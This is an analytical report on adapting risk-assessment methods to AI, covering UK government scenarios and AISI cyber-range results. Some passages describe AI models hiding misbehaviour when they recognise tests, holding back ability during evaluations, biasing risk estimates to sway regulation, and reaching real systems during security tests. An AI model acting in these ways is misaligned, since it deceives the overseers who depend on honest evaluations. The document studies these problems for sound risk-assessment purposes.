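Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using language models to estimate the risks of AI. The model making the estimates has much the same design as the systems it is assessing, so they may share blind spots. A more capable model might also infer that its answers will affect how people regulate AI, and bias them accordingly.

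Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, have already found evidence of a milder bias. They asked models to estimate salaries from job descriptions, and changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%. It is unclear whether such a bias would raise or lower an estimate of risk, because a model that overrates AI might overestimate what criminals can do with it or how much it will help defenders.

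Jackson and colleagues reply that these problems do not justify excluding simulated experts altogether, because human experts are scarce. They call for careful validation, a mixture of methods, and human oversight. They point out that officials may trust a human panel more even when a model forecasts equally well.

This reply is convincing for ordinary mistakes, which should also show up on questions with known answers, but much less so for a model that answers honestly only when people can check. Using another developer's model would help, although models trained on similar text may share a bias. Human experts could also check a random sample. If they examined 50 of 1,890 scores and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of all the scores were seriously wrong. That could still mean about 110 bad scores, and in the four-factor example changing one score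 turned two stable worlds into a cycle.

### When more detail is worth having

Participants in the workshop were sceptical of adding more detail to a model just because estimates are easy to get, because a complex model built on poor data can look precise even when its results depend on guesses.

But leaving an interaction out is also a guess, and it can be a worse one. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, treating the steps as independent gave a 3.1% chance of success. Including the attacker's AI model as a common cause gave 29.5%, but this version needs 11 probabilities instead of five. The most important of them is the chance that a capable model succeeds at each step. If the analyst can say only that it is between 80% and 95%, the whole attack has a 16% to 39% chance of success, which is a wide range but more useful than a precise 3.1%.

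Estimating a separate correlation for each of the ten pairs of steps would take more guesses than adding the common cause, and would be harder to justify. Extra detail is generally worth adding if someone can give a reason for it and a plausible value would change the decision.

Analysts can also reserve the experts' time for the estimates that affect the results. Drury and colleagues cite UK government guidance to start with rough estimates and use them to choose which quantities to elicit formally. For a cross-impact matrix, an analyst could roughly estimate all 1,890 scores, perhaps with a language model's help, then change each by a point to see whether the consistent configurations change. She should also change several at once, since some scores may matter only in combination. If 40 scores affect the configurations, a panel could spend ten minutes on each and finish in a day.

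## Where the methods transfer poorly to AI

However carefully a panel chooses its scores, they describe AI as it was on the day of the meeting. Most of the methods come from fields where that matters less. The argument for borrowing them is that they have given useful results for nuclear plants and energy planning, where five conditions roughly hold:

1. The list of factors is nearly complete.
2. Influences keep their strength over the period studied.
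3. The thing studied does not react to the study.
4. Failures happen often enough to check the model.
5. Analysts finish before the thing they are studying changes.

None of the five conditions that these methods rely on holds fully for AI, but some methods depend on fewer of them than others. A fault tree that uses test scores needs all five, while a role-play needs almost none because players can invent new factors and react to one another as they go. However, a role-play doesn't produce an estimate.

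### Incomplete lists

Engineers can list a reactor's parts and the ways each part can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk assessment works in nuclear power and aerospace for this reason, and that general-purpose AI has no such limits on how it can fail because people use it in open-ended settings. AI failures can also be harder to notice than a stopped pump, because a chatbot may state a wrong dose as confidently as the right one.

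This problem affects fault trees most, because a route to harm that nobody listed is left out of the total. In the hospital example, the calculated chance of losing patient records for weeks was 0.84% a year, and every route began with criminals obtaining a model. Suppose the hospital also uses an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of deleting the records and the backups by mistake. The real risk is then 1.8%, and better data on the listed steps would not correct the estimate.

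Broad factors such as "capability" are harder to overlook, so morphological analysis should hold up better. The UK government's scenarios offer a rare chance to check this, because officials wrote one set in 2023 and revised it in 2026.

### How the 2023 UK scenarios aged

GO-Science developed its first set of scenarios quickly, in time for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. GO-Science warned in the report that some aspects "may also soon become dated". The table compares some of the report's assumptions with what GO-Science reported in June 2026.

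| Assumption in the 2023 set | Position by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| At the low end of the capability scale, AI in 2030 only answers requests, under human oversight | AI agents plan and carry out long tasks with little human help |
| In "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 struggles with tasks that have several steps | The length of software task that leading models complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, measured in human working time |
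| In the same scenario, investors pull out suddenly in 2025 | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 |
| A few large companies will probably stay at the frontier | A few large companies still dominate it |

AI had passed the low end of the 2023 capability scale four years early. A scenario is not wrong just because it did not happen, but an official who tested a policy against "AI Disappoints" in 2026 would have been preparing for a world that was no longer possible. The new set keeps the idea of a market correction but moves it to 2028 in both scenarios where progress slows.

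A capability score of 1 also means something different in each set. In the 2026 set, even this lowest score describes systems that write nearly all code and are "substantially more capable than those available today". Some of the drop in capability between "Wild West" and its successor may come from this change in the scale, although the office meant the drop to represent a slowdown.

The factors lasted much better than the assumptions about them. The office kept all five after a review, with only small changes, but rewrote the evidence behind them. This is encouraging but fairly weak support for the method, because the office was judging its own list and a factor as broad as "capability" was very unlikely to become irrelevant.

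Better support comes from an outside group, the Centre for Future Generations, which chose its own factors in 2025. Its factors also cover how fast AI improves, who can download powerful models, whether developers can control AI's goals, and whether countries cooperate. The two teams may have read much of the same literature, but they disagreed about whether to include job losses, so neither simply copied the other.

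A factor can also stop being uncertain. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only the three scenarios that include it. It thought the open question for health policy was how well the UK would use advanced AI.

### Influences that change in strength

An energy planner can use decades of data to estimate how much demand falls when gas prices rise, and expect a similar effect next year. In AI, some of the most basic rates have changed in less than six months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that AI can complete reliably. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months,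 and newer models then beat the earlier projections.

If a quantity doubles every T months, its growth over t months is:

growth = 2^(t/T)

The November estimate implies 8-fold growth over two years, and the February estimate implies 34-fold growth. Part of the revision may reflect better data rather than a faster trend, but a risk model built on the November estimate would still have needed updating within three months.

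Rapid growth in AI abilities causes the most trouble for methods that fix the strength of each influence in advance, such as cross-impact balances and Bayesian networks with unchanging tables. Jackson and colleagues argue that the standard tools for measuring cyber risk have a similar problem, because they assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and so cannot account for AI that quickly changes which weaknesses attackers can use. Robust decision making copes better because analysts can test a plan against a wide range of growth rates from the start.

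Causal maps need only the direction of each influence, but for some of AI's political effects, analysts can't be sure even of that. The direction of an influence may usually last even when its strength changes. For example, more capable AI will presumably keep making break-ins easier. But in its notes on how the factors relate, the Government Office for Science says that more capable AI could drive an arms race or could push countries to cooperate.

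### Systems that react to being tested

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. In one of GO-Science's 2023 scenarios, set close to 2030, testers cannot tell whether a very advanced system is behaving well or has recognised the test. By 2026, experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop already considered this a practical worry.

The better models become at this, the more misleading the results. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test:

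rate seen in tests = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose an AI model misbehaves 5% of the time in real use, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises half of the tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, they will measure 0.5%. The new version will look five times as safe, although it behaves exactly as before in real use. Any fault tree, Bayesian network or safety case that relies on such tests will contain the same error.

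Tests of ability are partly protected against deception, because a model cannot break into a network by pretending. A success is therefore firm evidence that the model can do the task. A failure could mean that the model can't do it, that it held back, or that the testers failed to bring out its full ability. Assessors can put more trust in a result that shows a dangerous ability than in one that shows none.

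The tests can also affect the world outside them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Nuclear power has had this problem too, since the Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. An assessor should therefore include the evaluation itself among the hazards.

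People react to studies. Forecasts of more attacks may lead companies to improve their defences, which then makes the forecasts look wrong. Role-play handles this best because it is designed to explore how people react.

### Too few failures to check a model

Nuclear catastrophes are also rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, so they can check those parts of a risk estimate even when they cannot check the total.

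Estimating the total risk by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would take far too long. If a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance as high as 53%. Showing that the yearly chance is below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

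Predictions about smaller harms can be tested sooner, but the results can be hard to interpret. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then released security fixes at record rates. By late September, Martin writes, nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Someone whose risk model predicted a rise could say that the fixes had prevented it, that attackers needed more time, or that victims had not noticed. Each explanation is reasonable, so the lack of an observed rise is only weak evidence against the model.

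Modellers can avoid this problem by stating in advance what evidence would count against their models. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-enabled attacks to increase because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. This forecast could be properly tested if it included a date, a measure of attacks and an allowance for unreported ones.

The shortage of AI failures to check against is a bigger problem for quantified models and storylines that end in catastrophe than for filtered configurations and causal maps, which involve weaker claims and so leave less to check. But this also means a mistaken map could remain in use for years without anyone noticing.

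### Test networks beaten within months

A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants could take several years because the plants would run for decades. AI assessors have much less time, as AISI found with its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks used to test how well AI can carry out cyberattacks.

One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the attack. AISI warned that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and built harder ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest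 of these.

| Test network | First results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weak defences) | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview failed | The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

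*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports the newer version's results, and Faisal (2026) gives the number of runs on Zero Energy in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. Faisal adds that experts spent five months building Zero Energy and that AISI expected it to last for some time, but the two Astra models beat it the first time they tried.

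Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take control of the Windows systems in its research section. AISI told them only the goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

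Zorz lists several ways the test network differed from real ones. It had some automated protection, but nobody was defending it. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that helps protect passwords. A mistake in the router settings let the models skip an early stage. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. However, the models might have done better with a larger budget, better tools or a human partner. The test shows that AI can beat this kind of network, but it doesn't measure how often criminals would succeed against a real company.

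### What this does to a risk model built on older benchmarks

The capability scale in SaferAI's cyber models ends with an AI that solves every task on two older benchmarks. An AI that can break into a hardened network without help is probably at or near the top of that scale, where the estimated damage stops rising even if AI keeps improving.

Adding harder tasks would extend the scale, but experts would still have to judge what each new level means for attackers. Different tests also give very different impressions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that uses real software and hardware.

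| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model succeeded twice as often as the older one on medium challenges. On Zero Energy, the older model never succeeded and the newer one succeeded in every completed run, which few people would have predicted from the doubling on medium challenges. The older model also did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. This fits poorly with SaferAI's approach, in which experts imagine an AI that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it.

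Much of SaferAI's structure still applies, since damage depends on the same four factors. Slow elicitation is also a smaller problem than it seems. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of only about 1.3 during an eight-week study like SaferAI's, which is less than the disagreement between that study's human and simulated experts. At the same rate, task length would grow ninefold in the 15 months between the date on the first UK scenarios and their publication, so publishing promptly may matter more than finishing the analysis a few weeks sooner.

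### The case that transfer works better than critics say

The strict version of the transfer argument fails, but nuclear engineers did not meet its standard at first either. They began with no record of catastrophes to learn from, and their methods improved with use. Critics who reject a method because its estimates become outdated may also be overlooking the parts of it that last.

The UK's response to Zero Energy shows how risk estimates can go out of date while the recommended defences stay the same. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". As fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* explains, NCSC considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, yet it advises organisations to do the same things as before, only faster.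 In April, AISI had similarly recommended basics such as regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging.

Broad factors may even suit AI better than narrow ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. An analyst who tracked general capability could have expected this ability, while one who watched only for models trained to hack would have missed it.

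A list of factors that stays valid over time is enough for workshop participants looking for gaps in a plan, but a regulator with a numerical limit on risk needs numbers, which go out of date.

### Frequent updates and reusable parts

The obvious remedy is to update more often. AI Futures Project now revises its forecasts every few months, while the UK government took about two and a half years to replace its first scenarios. The necessary frequency depends on how much error the user can accept. To keep an estimate within a factor k of a quantity that doubles every T months, an analyst has to renew it every T × log₂(k) months. For a factor of 1.5 and a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is about every 12 weeks. If each round of interviews takes eight weeks, she will spend two-thirds of her time collecting estimates, and a full cross-impact matrix would take even longer.

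Reusing parts makes this more manageable. The Department of Health and Social Care kept the government's scenario framework, reinterpreted its factors for health and care, and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. "Access", for example, became the infrastructure and skills needed to use AI at scale. A quantified model could likewise have separate modules for attackers, break-ins and damage. After a result like Zero Energy, experts would first revisit the chance of a break-in, and would leave the cost of a hospital closure alone unless they had a reason to change it.

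Updates and reuse both encourage people to keep the old structure. An analyst who only replaces numbers will not discover a missing factor, so it would make sense to set aside time in each round for an outsider who has not seen the existing list.

### Comparing several models

Comparing several risk models of the same danger has been proposed but mostly not done, though people can already compare test results. AISI and Irregular both found that GPT-6 Astra was far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but their estimates of the improvement differ greatly. A government could reasonably act on the finding that Astra is better at hacking while treating the size of the improvement as unknown.

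### Early-warning signs

People use early-warning signs to judge which scenario they may be entering. The Government Office for Science asks users of its 2026 scenarios how they would know that one of the futures was approaching and what they would need to measure. For "Open Frontier", in which downloadable models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, a natural sign is how far the downloadable models lag behind. AISI has measured this lag for hacking and found it shorter than the 6 to 10 months it saw in 2025. But AISI cautions that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability. The shorter lag suggests that "Open Frontier" deserves more attention, but it does not show that the scenario has arrived.

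OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra is an example of a warning sign being used. OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for instance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company could not rule this out for Astra, so it increased its testing of safeguards. The results on Zero Energy suggest that this caution was justified, because the task was much like the one in the definition.

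The cyber ranges show how early a warning sign has to come. Eight months passed between the first success on The Last Ones and the announcement about Zero Energy. A regulator that needed six months to hire staff would have been ready before the announcement if it had started in April, but not if it had waited until August. The warning sign should therefore be success on an easier test than the one people fear AI will pass, even though this will cause some false alarms.

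### Checking parts against incidents

Analysts can also check individual steps of a risk model against real attacks. SaferAI began doing this by comparing the ransom payments its assumptions implied with an outside estimate. For a step that should succeed 30% of the time, 100 recorded attempts would give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so common steps would not take centuries to check. The attempts would have to be a representative sample, but investigators mostly see those that were detected.

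Incidents can also show that a risk model emphasises the wrong step. The AI models succeeded on Zero Energy through original research, but in most of the cases from summer 2026 they reached real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A risk model that relies on hacking puzzles could therefore be right about advanced attacks and still miss the most common way into real systems.

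Checking each step separately does not test how the steps combine. In the earlier five-step attack, the same per-step success rates were consistent with either a 3.1% or a 29.5% chance that the whole attack would succeed. To tell which was right, investigators would need to record which steps succeeded together in each attack, including attacks that failed partway.
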